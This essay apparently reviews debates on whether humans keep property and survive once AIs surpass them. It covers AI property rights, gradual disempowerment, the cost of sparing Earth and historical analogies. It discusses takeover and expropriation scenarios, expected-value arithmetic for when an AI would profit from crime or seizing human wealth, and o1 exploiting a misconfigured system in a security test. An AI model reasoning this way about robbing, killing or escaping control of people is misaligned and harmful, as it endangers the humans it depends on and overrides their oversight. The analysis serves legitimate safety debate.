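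One critic compared this to giving burglars money so that they don't have to sneak in at night. Whatever limits the law sets, some AIs would gain by secretly breaking them. In the critic's example, an AI could expect to double its net worth if its human business partners died in a pandemic, and it would have a 40% chance of getting caught if it started one. Barnett replied that different goals don't make conflict inevitable, citing the political scientist James Fearon's argument that rational opponents go to war because bargaining fails. The critic answered that the bargain here would be extortion, and that paying once would invite another demand.

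If a crime would double an AI's wealth but getting caught would cost it everything, a 40% chance of getting caught leaves it with an expected 1.2 times its current wealth, so the crime is profitable on average. At 50%, the AI only breaks even. An AI unwilling to gamble everything it owned would refuse at much lower risks. Property rights can therefore deter crime by giving AIs something to lose, but only if people catch offenders often enough.

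### The fear of being next

The peace Salib and Goldstein describe lasts only while people have something to sell. In *The case for AI property rights*, Guive Assadi tries to remove that condition. Assadi is chief of staff at Mechanize, the automation company that published *Life after work*. In the future he describes, people may do no useful work and live on income from land, bonds and shares. He argues that AIs would not rob them, because doing so would weaken the property rights that AIs also depend on.

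Assadi's main example is Alaska, which contains about $1 trillion of property, not counting what the federal government owns. The other 49 states could change the Constitution and take that property, and they could easily win a war. Assadi thinks they refrain partly out of concern for Alaskans, but more because owners elsewhere would wonder whether they were next. People who expected to lose what they made would also work and invest less, as happened in Russia under War Communism, so there would be less for anyone to buy.

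Assadi argues that AIs wouldn't need to share human values to uphold property rights that protect humans. Hunter-gatherers typically expect a successful hunter to share the kill and have sometimes murdered those who refused, so respect for private fortunes doesn't seem to be innate. He describes secure property as a focal point, a rule that many agents follow because each expects the others to.

A simple calculation shows how worried the AIs would have to be. Suppose people own a share h of all wealth, and the AIs seize it and divide it in proportion to what each already owns. If the seizure also creates a chance q that an AI will later lose everything, its expected wealth changes by a factor of

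(1 − q)/(1 − h)

The AI gains from taking human property if q, its chance of being robbed next, is smaller than h, the human share of wealth. If people own half of all wealth, q must be above 50% to deter the AI, but if they own 1%, anything above 1% is enough. By this reasoning, people get safer as their share shrinks, because there is less to steal. But h should measure the things AIs want, and people with 1% of all stock might still own much of the land. Other AIs might also find it easier to dismiss the robbery of a small, unusual group as an exception, which would lower q.

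Assadi accepts that his argument fails if AIs would gain by switching to a different rule. He considers three alternatives: property rights only for a single dominant AI, only for agents with superhuman coordination, or only for AIs. Daniel Filan, who interviewed him in episode 48 of the podcast AXRP, suggested a fourth.

### Owners who no longer work

Filan pointed out that people in other states are in much the same position as Alaskans, but an AI that does useful work is in a very different position from a human who does none. AIs could agree to protect the property rights of only those who produce something.

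Assadi replied by imagining three kinds of AI: A (the weakest), B and C. The A AIs do useful work now, but newer models will probably make them obsolete. They would then own property without working, just like the humans. A rule that lets others rob idle owners is therefore bad for the A AIs and for anyone else who expects to become an idle owner.

This reply depends on continued progress in AI. Filan thought such progress plausible, but he suggested that engineers could make AIs easy to upgrade, so older ones stayed useful. Assadi asked why people couldn't be upgraded too. An AI might also avoid the problem by leaving its property to a newer AI with the same goal. If it cared only about that goal, it would lose nothing by retiring, and a rule against idle owners wouldn't threaten it.

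Filan then imagined AIs so good that they would never become obsolete. They would do 60% of the work, and weaker AIs would do the other 40%. The top AIs wouldn't fear being robbed next, after humans. Assadi answered that the weaker AIs still might, and could strike or demand higher pay. Suppose the economy's yearly income is 100, of which people receive 2 from their property and the weaker AIs earn 40. The top AIs would gain at most 2 a year by robbing people, and they would lose that gain if the weaker AIs responded by demanding 5% more pay, which is also 2.

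Filan objected that the top AIs could kill the weaker ones and run copies of themselves on the same computers. Americans have no such temptation in Alaska, since they can't copy themselves. Assadi replied that the weaker AIs could threaten to destroy their own hardware. He also expects small models to remain the cheapest way to do simple, repetitive work, so if the top AIs killed the existing ones, they would have to build more. But instead of killing the weaker AIs, the top AIs could promise them that their property was safe. How well that worked would depend on how reliably AIs could make promises to one another.

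### AIs that coordinate better than people

If AIs could act together as one agent, they wouldn't need property rights to keep the peace among themselves. Assadi doubts that greater intelligence would let them do this. Even rational parties fail to reach agreements because they hide information about their strength or can't commit to keeping a promise. AIs could show one another their code, but neural networks are hard to interpret, even for the AIs that run on them. They could jointly build a "treaty bot", an AI that enforces an agreement, but one party might hide a back door in it.

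AIs could exclude people if they coordinated much better than people do, even if imperfectly. Assadi answers with the example of Amazon and a man selling ice cream on a beach. The man may never understand Amazon's corporate structure or software, yet Amazon doesn't take his ice cream. Assadi concludes that even a very unsophisticated owner can stay safe if both parties grew up in the same system of property rights. But Amazon faces courts and police that can overpower it. The example shows that law can restrain a sophisticated company, but not that sophisticated agents would maintain the law by themselves.

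Filan compared people's position with that of pigs, which most people eat even though not killing them might set a better example for future AIs. Assadi replied that animals don't respect anyone's rights, so they aren't part of a system of mutual restraint. He added that most people have never considered how AIs might judge their conduct, whereas AIs will know that more advanced AIs are coming.

Filan also doubted that language was the last great leap in coordination. AIs might be able to check whether a potential partner would cheat by accurately simulating it in a thousand situations. Assadi found another leap plausible, but replied that some AIs might miss it and fear exclusion themselves, or that people might be upgraded enough to take part. Still, a method that let AIs trust one another's promises would weaken his main argument, because they could rob people and convincingly promise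 not to rob each other.

As for a rule that protects only AIs, Assadi sees no reason why AIs should unite against people. Most groups that could go to war don't, and alliances that mix humans and AIs seem just as natural. He thinks a split between humans and AIs becomes more likely if people deny AIs all rights, because that gives AIs a shared grievance.

One theft could still lead to others. Filan imagined that each AI has a 0.5% chance of taking some human property, and that once one had done so, the others would have less reason to hold back. If 200 AIs acted independently, the chance that at least one would take property is 63%. Assadi found this somewhat concerning and suggested that AIs might police one another to protect the system.

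### Would there be time?

Assadi's argument doesn't work against a single AI that can do everything it needs by itself, because it has no trading partners to scare off and no rivals who might later seize its property. He therefore relies on AI improving gradually, with many systems of different abilities working alongside people and coming to depend on the same law. When he wrote, the best models could solve math olympiad problems but struggled to book a flight. He took this unevenness as a sign that AIs would need human partners for a long time.

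The main threat to this picture is a software intelligence explosion, in which AIs improve their own software faster and faster without needing more chips. Assadi uses a model by Tom Davidson and Daniel Eth that depends on r, the number of times software efficiency doubles each time cumulative research effort doubles. Suppose AIs do all the research on a fixed number of chips, and software that is twice as efficient does twice as much research. If r is 2, each doubling of efficiency takes about 71% as long as the one before, so a first doubling that takes six months is followed by one that takes about four months and another that takes three. If r is 0.5, each doubling takes twice as long as the one before, so after the first six months, the next two doublings take 12 and 24 months.

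Assadi thinks there is about an even chance that r has been above 1 for AI in recent years. But AI research has had a growing supply of chips and data, and an explosion driven only by software would have to do without new chips and produce its own data. He therefore puts the chance of such an explosion at 5 to 10%. In the interview he also put the risk of human extinction or something similar at roughly 5 to 10% if AIs have property rights, and perhaps twice that if they don't.

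He last edited the post in January 2026, and AI has since taken on much more of the work of AI research. In a September 2026 post on measuring the pace of AI development, Anthropic estimated that its model Claude led 26% of the company's AI research and development in August, under human supervision, up from less than 1% in February. In November 2026, METR reported in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure* that public models could complete tasks that take a skilled person up to 27 hours, and estimated that this length was doubling about every 3.6 months.

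The evidence from Google DeepMind is mixed. Decrypt's October 2026 article *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet* reported that the company had seen no significant speed-up in its AI progress, although AI wrote most of its production code. About 88% of code changes still needed a human to steer or contribute. A month later, The News International's *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* reported that Koray Kavukcuoglu, an executive at the lab, called AI's help in building its successors a major factor in recent gains.

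None of these figures measures r. METR's trend reflects more chips and data as well as better software, and AIs that lead a quarter of a company's research still depend on people for the rest. But AIs seem to be taking over research quickly, which suggests that the chance of an explosion is higher than Assadi's 5 to 10%, though DeepMind's steady progress suggests it isn't much higher.

Even without an explosion, the law may not keep up with AI progress. If METR's trend continued for the two years that a bill might take to pass, AIs would go from completing tasks that take a person about a day to completing tasks that take more than a working year. Salib and Goldstein themselves describe legal change as slow and laborious, so they want lawmakers to begin before they need the new rules.

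### Who would get AI's wages?

If AIs own what they earn, people lose the income they would have received as the AIs' owners. Suppose an economy earns 100, of which 60 comes from AI work and 40 from land and other property. If people own everything, including the AIs, they receive all 100. If AIs keep their wages and pay a 10% tax on them, people receive 46, with 40 from property and 6 from the tax. People's share keeps falling if the AIs save their wages and buy land and stocks.

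This also raises the question of why any company would build such AIs. Filan put a version of this question to Salib in episode *44* (2025), asking, as Assadi recalls it, whether the proposal was secretly a plan to pause AI development. Assadi answers that companies would train AIs that chose to hand over their wages. If nobody could do this reliably, companies would have less reason to build AIs, so the policy would act as a pause only when alignment was hard. He also suggests letting companies own a share of each AI's future income.

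Assadi thinks this would give companies a better incentive than the fear of rebellion does. A company that builds a dangerous AI imposes most of the risk on everyone else, but it would bear the whole loss if its AI refused to pay. Filan replied that a company able to make an AI hand over its wages could presumably make it safe in other ways, so property rights would add little. Assadi agreed that they would matter much less if alignment were guaranteed to last. He expects AIs' values to drift as companies build and copy new generations, and wants a system that still protects people's property when that happens.

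Assadi suggested testing whether it would be hard to train an AI to pay its wages to its creator once METR's time horizon measure reached 10 hours. Filan declined to make a prediction but guessed that trouble was more likely at a time horizon of around six months. The measure has since passed 10 hours, but nobody has run the test because AIs still can't legally earn wages.

Salib and Goldstein accept that property rights could make an AI more dangerous if it has intermediate strength and uses its earnings to become strong enough to win with almost no losses. They think rights make little difference if an AI is already that strong, or if it is weak enough for people to control easily. Without rights, they argue, the intermediate AI would probably have attacked earlier, so at worst rights delay the conflict. The delay could still harm people, because they might have won the earlier fight.

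Assadi thinks AIs will end up owning most property whatever people do, because AIs will earn higher wages and invest them. That is not obvious if people continue to own the AIs. His proposal looks best if people will lose control of AIs anyway, because people would then give up only income they couldn't have kept. If people could keep control, they would be giving up a great deal of income for protection they might not need.

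### Losing resources without a theft

Humans could lose their property without AIs breaking any law, because laws can change. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit et al., 2025) argues that people could lose their influence over the economy, culture and government without any AI planning a takeover. Institutions serve people partly because they need workers, customers, taxpayers and soldiers. As AI takes over these roles, institutions have less reason to respond to what people want.

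Each loss can make the next more likely. Companies that replace workers with AI get richer and can spend more on lobbying. They win laws that favor automation, which makes them richer still. A government that gets most of its revenue from AI companies can also ignore its citizens more easily. People might keep the right to vote but have less and less influence over what governments do.

Tax law could have the same effect. A family might own land worth $100,000 and shares worth $400,000, paying a 2% annual tax on the land ($2,000) and receiving a 4% annual dividend on the shares ($16,000). If demand from data centers raises the value of the land by 20% a year while the shares grow by 10%, the tax exceeds the dividend after about 24 years. The family could sell the land for nearly $8 million, but the land under any other home would also be getting more expensive.

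The tax applies to AIs and people alike, so the family can't say that anyone has robbed them. An AI that earns far more from its land than it owes in tax could support the tax without fearing for its own property, which is a problem for Assadi's argument. The argument still applies to taxes that could also hurt many AIs, such as a heavy tax on savings.

Salib and Goldstein's point about foreign companies doesn't help people here either. Governments avoid ruinous taxes on those companies because they would lose the companies' business. An AI-run economy would lose little if people who did no work could no longer afford their homes. Land taxes would still help people if the revenue went to them, so who controls the government matters more than the tax.

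Critics of *Gradual Disempowerment* reply that people with loyal, capable AI advisers would see the loss of human influence coming. The advisers could explain harmful bills, watch politicians and help voters organize. They could also vote people's shares to keep companies serving their human owners. *Gradual Disempowerment* argues that it isn't enough for each AI to do what its designers intend, because anyone who held back to preserve human influence could lose out to competitors who didn't. People who followed their advisers' warnings might still be unable to change the law on their own. Loyal advisers would help most while people still had enough votes and money to act on the advice.

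A second objection is that people could have a smaller share of power without becoming poor. Small groups such as the Amish keep their property and way of life in a country they don't control. This is encouraging, but the Amish also work, vote and have courts that protect them. People whose only income came from property would have to rely more on their votes and the courts, the protections that *Gradual Disempowerment* describes as fading.

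### Institutions weaker than the agents they govern

Many proposals for sharing AI's wealth involve letting markets produce as much as they can and then giving people money. They rest on the second welfare theorem, which states that, under certain conditions, a market can reach any efficient distribution of goods if a government first redistributes wealth. In *Post-AGI Economies*, Perrier (2026) asks what further conditions the theorem would need in an economy with superintelligent agents.

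He defines such an economy as one with at least one AI that is much more capable than institutions at some class of tasks they need for checking, responding or enforcing. Suppose a regulator can check 100 contracts a day while an AI can write 10,000 that need checking. The AI then outperforms the regulator a hundredfold at a task the regulator needs to do, even if it is no better than a person at most other things. An economy could therefore meet this definition before any AI was superintelligent in Bostrom's sense.

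Perrier lists seven conditions that the standard method of proof needs in such an economy. Several matter directly for people's resources:

- **Manipulation.** No agent may change what people want after they receive their money and before they spend it, unless the plan has allowed for this. Suppose a government gives a family $50,000 for food and housing, and an AI persuades them to spend most of it on a digital companion. The sale is voluntary, but the family ends up without what the transfer was meant to provide.
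- **Rights that money can't replace.** If no payment would make up for losing a right, the law has to protect the right itself.
- **Self-modification and copying.** Rules or prices must cover AIs that rewrite or copy themselves, if doing so would affect the outcome. A plan for a hundred AI owners may not work for a million.
- **Verification.** Institutions must be able to tell whether people have really received what the plan gave them, or whether the records only make it look that way.

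The theorem's main lesson is that a government can't secure people's income just by choosing the right transfers. It must also be able to enforce rights and detect cheating by agents that may be better than it is at law and deception. The theorem doesn't show that sharing wealth is impossible, because a different method might work where the standard one fails, and it doesn't estimate how likely each failure is.

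The early argument that laws are easier to check than values is weaker when an AI is far more capable than its inspectors. An inspector can verify that a company gives its workers breaks, but may be unable to follow a chain of contracts written by such an AI. People could hire other AIs as inspectors, but they would then have to know whether those AIs were honest, which is again a question about values.

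## The cost of sparing humans in a very rich economy

Even with nothing to sell, no way to defend themselves and no law that AIs respected, people might survive if keeping them alive cost almost nothing. The solar system holds vastly more energy and matter than Earth does, so some technologists expect superintelligent AIs to build elsewhere and leave Earth alone. Whether they are right depends on how much AIs would give up by sparing people and whether AIs would have any reason to do so.

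### Earth's share of the sunlight

Imagine a Dyson sphere, a shell of solar collectors that surrounds the Sun and catches all its light. At Earth's distance from the Sun, d, the light spreads over a sphere with an area of 4πd². Earth blocks a disc with an area of πr², where r is its radius. Since r is about 6.4 million meters and d about 150 billion, Earth's share of the light is

πr² ÷ 4πd² = (6.4 million ÷ 150 billion)² ÷ 4

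or about 4.5 parts in 10 billion. An AI that left a gap in the sphere for Earth would give up that fraction of its energy income.

In *The Sun is big, but superintelligences will not spare Earth*, Yudkowsky compares this to asking Bernard Arnault, a French billionaire with a fortune of $170 billion, for $77. Arnault could easily afford it, but that gives him no reason to send the money. He might spend $77 on a fancy cookie, but Yudkowsky argues that this would depend far more on whether he wanted the cookie than on his having $170 billion. An AI that placed no value on people would collect the last sliver of sunlight for the same reason it collected the rest. People could offer to pay for the light but, as in the hot dog example, the AI might get more from using the light itself than from anything people could make with it.

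Yudkowsky adds that an AI that cared about people could keep them alive even if the solar system were small. A human body runs on about 100 watts, so eight billion people need 800 gigawatts of food energy, roughly five millionths of the sunlight that reaches Earth. Farming takes much more light than that, because crops turn little of it into food, but Earth alone receives plenty.

Some readers objected that Arnault gives to charity. One put his donations at around $100 million, enough for over a million gifts of $77. Yudkowsky answers that Arnault spends on his own purposes, and that even if he gave out $77 at random, he would run out of money after about two billion gifts and would have missed nearly everything he could have funded. Another reader made the better objection that Arnault couldn't give $77 to each of the billions of people who could ask for it, but there is only one Earth to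 save, and he would probably pay $77 to save a harmless alien species from extinction. This seems right about Arnault because he presumably cares a little about such things, so whether it applies to AIs depends on what they will want.

### Would an AI stop at modest resources?

An AI that was content with a few gigawatts would have no use for a Dyson sphere. Yudkowsky expects at least some AIs to want far more power, partly because of their developers' commercial incentives. If a company's AI escaped into the woods and ran harmlessly on one solar panel, the company would count it as a failure and build another.

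He also thinks that training AIs on hard problems makes them persistent. His example is a 2024 security test in which OpenAI's o1 model had to break into a program and retrieve hidden text, but a bug in the test had kept the program from starting. The model scanned the network, found a misconfigured control system, and used it to start a new copy of the program that printed the text.

Suppose an AI has a hundred goals and can fully achieve 99 of them. If more energy always helps slightly with the last one, the AI always has a reason to acquire more. Even an AI that prefers to do little work might build another that never stops working, because that could be the easiest way to get the work done.

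Yudkowsky and Soares develop these points on the website for their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. *Can we just make it lazy?* argues that customers don't want an AI that is lazy about their requests. *It's Hard to Get Robust Laziness* argues that planning is simpler and more stable when an AI just pushes the world in one direction than when it limits how hard it pushes and never builds anything that pushes harder.

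These arguments are weaker than they look. The o1 model worked hard to finish a task, which is different from having a goal that can never be completed. Customers want a persistent AI, but they also want it to stay within its budget and stop when the job is done, so competition doesn't obviously favor AIs that always want more resources. A lazy AI might also avoid building a tireless one that it couldn't control, as the paperclip maker does in Gans's argument.

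But people would need more than one modest AI. If even one powerful AI wanted everything, the others would have to restrain it. Modest AIs also might not protect people. *Can the AI be satisfied* points out that an AI that could achieve all its goals without killing anyone still might not bother to avoid killing people if it didn't care about them at all.

### How much concern would be enough?

The best-known exchange on this question followed Nate Soares's *But why would the AI kill us?* (2023). Soares argued that an AI indifferent to people would use up what they need to live. Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, replied that Soares should quantify this. Christiano guessed that killing everyone would increase an AI's resources by between a trillionth and a billionth. With so little to gain, even a very weak preference for keeping people alive, or for killing them, would matter more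 than the resources.

A trillionth of world income is about $100 a year. Christiano pointed out that people would collectively spend far more than that on causes such as preserving the environment or respecting gods they doubt exist. He expects AIs' preferences to be messy too, and sees many ways an AI could come to care slightly about the civilization that created it. He still put the chance that an AI takeover would kill billions of people at about 50%.

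Soares answered that an AI might well care a little about something like humans, but would then probably build an improved imitation of them. *Won't AIs care at least a little about humans?*, from the book's website, gives the fullest version of this reply. Human conservationists who could redesign nature might remove the parasites that eat other animals alive, and an AI that wanted to preserve humans might likewise want to edit humans. The AI might grant everybody's wishes within a small energy budget until somebody wished for the end of humanity. It might count all animals nearly equally and build a paradise for nematodes, the tiny worms that outnumber every other kind of animal. Yudkowsky and Soares offer these as illustrations, not predictions.

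The examples show many ways slight concern could go wrong, but not how often it would. An AI that cared about what people want could avoid several of these outcomes by asking them. Ryan Greenblatt, who took up the question in Redwood Research's *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover* in autumn 2025, thinks this sort of concern is reasonably likely. In the comments there, he asked whether humans who met aliens attached to their planet would do anything to them that the aliens considered as bad as death. A critic replied that respect for what others want is only one of a huge number of possible motives, and that if AIs were likely to have it, alignment would be mostly solved. Greenblatt answered that humans have some of this respect, even though it is just as small a share of the motives they could have had. Humans are only one example, and they were produced by evolution rather than training,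 so their case should make people less sure that AIs will lack such concern, but it doesn't make it likely that AIs will have it.

Another commenter questioned what "slight" means. Suppose an AI can reach a billion galaxies and sparing Earth would mean giving up one of them. If the AI sets aside a fixed share of its resources for people, a billionth is enough. But it might instead decide how to use each galaxy separately, and then it would spare Earth only if it valued Earth more than anything else it could do with a galaxy. The commenter compared this to a shopper who values peaches at $5 and apples at 5 cents, and who buys only peaches rather than spending 1% of the grocery budget on apples.

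An AI of the second kind becomes no more likely to spare people as it gets richer. If it could reach a trillion galaxies, sparing Earth would take a smaller share of its wealth but would still mean giving up one galaxy. The theorem by Benson-Tilsen and Soares assumes this kind of AI. Greenblatt replied that he means the first kind of concern, and that people often show it. He thinks even fairly calculating people wouldn't kill everyone on Earth to gain a galaxy. His critics doubt that an advanced AI would share this trait. So the argument from low cost requires AIs to have at least some minimum amount of the first kind of concern.

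### Costs that arrive before the Dyson sphere

The $77 comparison describes an AI that already controls the Sun's entire output. Long before then, while most of their industry was still on Earth, AIs would have to decide whether to spare people. The 800 gigawatts of food energy that people need is about two quadrillionths of the Sun's output but 4% of the energy the world uses today.

Nobody knows how long the early period would last. Epoch AI's *The missing half of AI futurism debates* (2026) says that almost nobody has worked out how quickly AIs could build things like Dyson spheres. It cites only one public analysis of this kind, by Damon Binder, who designed a simple solar power system for robots to build and found that its capacity could double in weeks. The world's present energy use would have to double about 44 times to match the Sun's output. At one doubling a month, AIs would reach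 that level in under four years, if they could keep up that pace in space.

Christiano thinks the pollution from rapid industrial growth is a more plausible threat than the Dyson sphere. He guesses that keeping Earth livable would delay AIs by closer to a month than a year. Any delay permanently loses some resources, because the expansion of the universe keeps carrying galaxies out of reach. A spacecraft leaving today could eventually reach places up to about 16 billion light-years away, and that limit shrinks by about one light-year for each year of waiting. A month's delay therefore loses about 16 trillionths of the reachable volume, which is less than Earth's share of the sunlight.

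But an AI loses this little from delay only if it cares about the distant future as much as the present. With a yearly discount factor of 0.95, a month's delay loses it 0.4% of everything it hopes to gain. Greenblatt warns that slight concern for people might not be enough to spare them if a month's delay lost the AI much more than a millionth, and any yearly discount factor below about 0.99999 would make the loss greater than a millionth. He adds that impatient AIs would be more willing to make deals with people. Patience made the replacement option more attractive in the game theory examples, but here it allows slight concern for people to outweigh the loss from delay.

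Competition could also make delay dangerous for an AI. If industry doubles every month, an AI that waits a month while its rival keeps building ends up half the rival's size. Christiano considers conflict between AIs the most likely reason for humanity to die after a takeover. An AI that waited even a few days while its rivals kept building might lose a war against them, though the AIs would lose almost nothing if they all waited.

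**Waste heat.** AIs could kill everybody with waste heat even if they wanted nothing that people own. Machines turn nearly all the energy they use into heat. Solar panels on the ground add little, since most of that sunlight would have warmed the ground anyway, but fusion reactors and power beamed down from space add a lot. Heat equal to 1% of the sunlight Earth absorbs would raise the average temperature by about 0.7°C, and 10% would raise it by about 7°C. If the world's present energy use doubled every month and all of it added heat, it would pass 1% in about six months and 10% in just over nine. After 13 months, the extra heat would exceed the sunlight Earth absorbs, and the planet would be more than 50°C hotter.

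AIs could avoid boiling the oceans by limiting industry on Earth, or they could protect people in a way that uses fewer resources. Greenblatt estimates that preserving Earth would probably take less than a billionth of AIs' long-run resources. Keeping people in shelters while the oceans boiled would take less, and storing them as uploads, or digital copies of their brains, might take about a trillionth. An AI that cared only slightly about humans might choose the option that used the least.

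**Interference.** Soares argues that people who have built one superintelligence could build another, which might seriously rival the first, and that killing people would be easier than watching them closely enough to prevent this. The researcher Carl Shulman replied that AIs could assign several superintelligent guards to each person, using an amount of energy that isn't large compared with the energy in the person's food. Christiano likewise thinks that even a moderately advanced AI civilization could make itself almost perfectly safe from people with less than a trillionth of its resources.

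These replies apply better to AIs that have already taken control. Christiano accepts that weaker AIs might kill a great many people during a takeover, either to carry out threats or because they have no other way to keep people from stopping them. Greenblatt points out that an early mass killing could provoke a stronger response or lose the AI human allies it still needed. An AI that could gain control gradually might therefore do better to avoid killing people.

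### Keeping people to sell later

An AI that doesn't care about people might still preserve them if it expected to meet someone who does. Yudkowsky has mentioned the possibility of humans "being stored and sold to aliens a billion years later", and Soares also finds it plausible. Even a small expected payment would be enough, because storing people would use so little of the AI's resources. The AI might also spare people to show other powerful AIs that it doesn't turn on those who helped it. One reader compared this to asking whether Arnault would kill his mother for $77 if other billionaires would find out.

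In a stranger version, the buyer is someone the AI never meets, who might be simulating its world and might reward it for sparing humans. *You can, in fact, bamboozle an unaligned AI into sparing your life* traces this idea to a 2007 message-board post by Rolf Nelson. The AI can't rule this out. If it saw a one-in-a-million chance of a reward worth a thousandth of its resources, the expected reward would be a billionth of its resources, roughly enough to cover the cost of sparing humans. Soares has argued against relying on such schemes. One difficulty is that other imaginable simulators might reward the AI for doing something else with people.

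Some buyers might want humans living freely on Earth, while others might want a zoo or an unaltered recording. One commenter argued that stored brain scans would appeal to the widest range of buyers, because an AI could use them to rebuild people and their surroundings later. So an AI that kept humans to sell might well scan everyone and then clear the planet.

### What are the odds?

Greenblatt guessed there was an 85% chance that, after a takeover, AIs would have at least a slight motive to keep people alive, whether from their own concern or from trade. Even then, he thought there was a 20% chance that the motive wouldn't be enough, because of impatience, competition or neglect. That leaves about a 70% chance that slight motives would exist and save people from being killed by industrial growth. After adding deaths from the takeover itself and from AIs that actively wanted to harm people,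 he arrived at a 25% chance of extinction and expected about half of all people to die.

He became somewhat less optimistic in the later discussion, raising his estimate of the chance that industrial growth would kill most people to about 35%. He also put only a 35% chance on AIs caring enough about humans to spend more than a ten-billionth of their resources on keeping them alive. He put a 75% chance on trade leading AIs to spend that much, but only if they take deals with distant or unseen partners seriously and nobody pays more for a different outcome. His optimism depends more on partners who would pay AIs to spare humans than on AIs' kindness, and there is no evidence yet about whether such partners exist.

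John Clark Levin, replying in 2026, thinks people are unlikely to die as a side effect of industrial growth, because they would fight back unless AIs disarmed them almost instantly. He expects either relatively few deaths or extinction. If he is right, an AI's decision whether to spare people would depend less on the price of sunlight than on how much of a threat they posed to it while they could still fight.

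## Historical cases: horses, conquered peoples and secure minorities

Nobody has observed how a superintelligence treats people, so pessimists and optimists both look to cases in which one group grew much stronger than another or stopped needing its work. Pessimists usually cite horses and Native Americans, while optimists cite Indian princes, or towns where trading partners learned to live in peace.

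### Horses

In 1983 the economist Wassily Leontief predicted that human work would lose its importance, just as horses' work had. Brynjolfsson and McAfee, in *Will Humans Go the Way of Horses?*, point out that for decades new technology didn't seem to harm horses. Between 1840 and 1900, while railroads replaced stagecoaches, the number of horses and mules in the United States grew sixfold to more than 21 million. By 1960, after cars and tractors had spread, only about three million were left. In 1900, 60 years of data would have supported the argument that machines always create new work for horses.

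According to *Reshaping the Landscape* (Olmstead and Rhode 2001), the number of horses and mules on farms peaked at 26.7 million in 1918. Early tractors could plow but could not weed between growing plants, so farmers kept horses for the jobs tractors did badly. Even in 1940, about four fifths of farms with tractors also had horses or mules.

Horses stayed in use partly because the price of a grown horse, adjusted for inflation, fell by more than half between 1915 and 1925. A pay cut can keep a worker employed in the same way. But breeders respond to the ratio of a horse's price to the cost of raising it. Olmstead and Rhode estimate that a lasting 10% fall in that ratio reduced the number of colts per horse by about 7 to 9%. By 1931 breeders were raising only about half the colts needed to maintain the horse population.

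Farmers shifted their investment away from horses long before the horses disappeared. From the mid-1920s, horses usually made up only 15 to 30% of the new power that farmers bought or bred, but they still supplied 60% of the pulling power on farms in 1930. If human work followed the same path, most people could still have jobs years after employers began investing in replacements.

Horses also lost value in places with hardly any tractors. In Kentucky, Tennessee, Alabama and Mississippi, only 1.3% of farms had a tractor in 1925, but the price of a horse had halved since 1920 because northern farms and cities were getting rid of theirs. Tractor dealers in California shipped their trade-in horses to the South. Workers whom AI replaces could likewise compete for the jobs that AI can't do and push down pay in them.

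The resource at stake was land. A grown farm horse ate the produce of about three acres of cropland a year, whether it worked or not. Feeding horses and mules took 93 million acres in 1915 and 5 million in 1960, and farmers used most of the freed land to grow food and fiber for people. In *The Use of Horses and Mules on Farms*, Csorba (1959) found that about two thirds of the farms still working these animals in 1956 used them for less than ten days a year, mainly with light equipment such as planters. Horses could still do some useful work, but ten days of it hardly justified a year's feed. About 49% of the horses and mules that left farms in 1956 were made into animal food, mostly for dogs and cats.

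Horses are a good guide to what can happen to wages but a poorer one to what happens to owners, because a horse that owned its three acres could have leased them to a wheat farmer. *Why comparative advantage does not help horses* adds that horses never chose to trade with anyone, since a farmer decided both what a horse did and whether it lived. Brynjolfsson and McAfee note that people can own capital, vote and revolt. Their example is Alaska's oil fund, which voters created and which paid each eligible resident $1,884 in 2014. These advantages depend on people keeping some power over the economy or the government.

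The speed of the decline would also differ. The number of farm horses fell by almost 90% in 42 years, about two horse lifetimes, and much of the fall came from breeders raising fewer colts. A human population that shrank only because fewer children were born would take well over a century to fall that far.

The United States now has about 6.7 million horses, according to EquiManagement's *Horse Industry Statistics Veterinarians Should Know*. That is more than twice the 1960 figure, although the older count covered only farms. People keep nearly all of them for recreation. Horse numbers recovered because Americans grew richer and many of them liked horses. This is a hopeful example of provision by gift, but it applies only to a species whose owners are fond of it.

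### Buying and taking land in North America

In 1994 the economists Terry Anderson and Fred McChesney asked when settlers and Native American tribes fought over land and when they negotiated. According to The American Conservative's *Raiding and Trading in the American West*, they found that the choice depended on how much each side stood to lose by fighting compared with negotiating, so better weapons on one side made fighting more likely. Their answer resembles Thompson's rule for an AI that wants zinc.

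The record fits this fairly well. Reason's *The War-Treaty Ratio* reports that treaties far outnumbered battles in every decade from 1790 to 1840, but battles outnumbered treaties over the next three decades. Anderson and McChesney link the change to the standing army the government set up during the Mexican War of the 1840s. Before then, settlers who wanted land usually had to fight for it themselves or rely on local militias.

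Suppose buying a valley costs 6 and conquering it costs 8. Settlers who have to do their own fighting will buy it. If an army bears 5 of the 8, conquest costs the settlers only 3 and they prefer it, even though buying would cost the country as a whole less. An AI could face the same incentive if a government or other AIs supplied the force.

The Independent Institute puts the total paid for Native American land by the twentieth century at about $800 million. Spread over the area of the 48 contiguous states, that comes to about 40 cents an acre. The government charged settlers at least $1.25 an acre for much of the nineteenth century.

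A treaty could also be a purchase made under threat. Wood (1992), in *The elasticity of force*, modeled the negotiations and concluded that the government used its military strength to push down the price of land. *Settler Colonialism Coercion and Activism* (2020) likewise argues that dealings that avoided open war were often coercive. If a tribe wanted 6 for its land but could resist only enough to make conquest cost the buyer 2, the buyer had little reason to offer more than 2. In the same way, people could agree to every trade with a much stronger AI, without any violence, and still end up with very little.

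In *Effects of land dispossession and forced migration on Indigenous peoples*, Farrell, Burow and McConnell (2021) compared the historical and present-day lands of 380 tribes and found that the tribes had lost 98.9% of their land, according to EcoWatch's *Dispossession, Forced Relocation Left Indigenous People to Suffer Ravages of Climate Crisis*. Decades in which treaties outnumbered battles did not prevent this loss.

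### Was removal irrational?

Assadi argues that total expropriation has been rare and that the American case made little economic sense. He contrasts Thomas Jefferson, who wanted tribes to give up hunting for modern farming so that they would need much less land, with Andrew Jackson, who broke the government's agreements and sent the Cherokees and other tribes west. Assadi thinks Jackson's policy hurt Americans a great deal, because tribes farther west learned that the United States did not keep its word and had more reason to fight.

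Jefferson's policy hardly gave tribes secure property either. In AXRP's *Guive Assadi on AI Property Rights*, Assadi guesses that farming tribes would have needed perhaps 10% of their land, and he calls the transfer of the rest a "semi-coerced sale". He considers the plan economically rational but doesn't claim it was just. A rational AI might likewise leave people enough land for efficient farms and press them to sell the rest.

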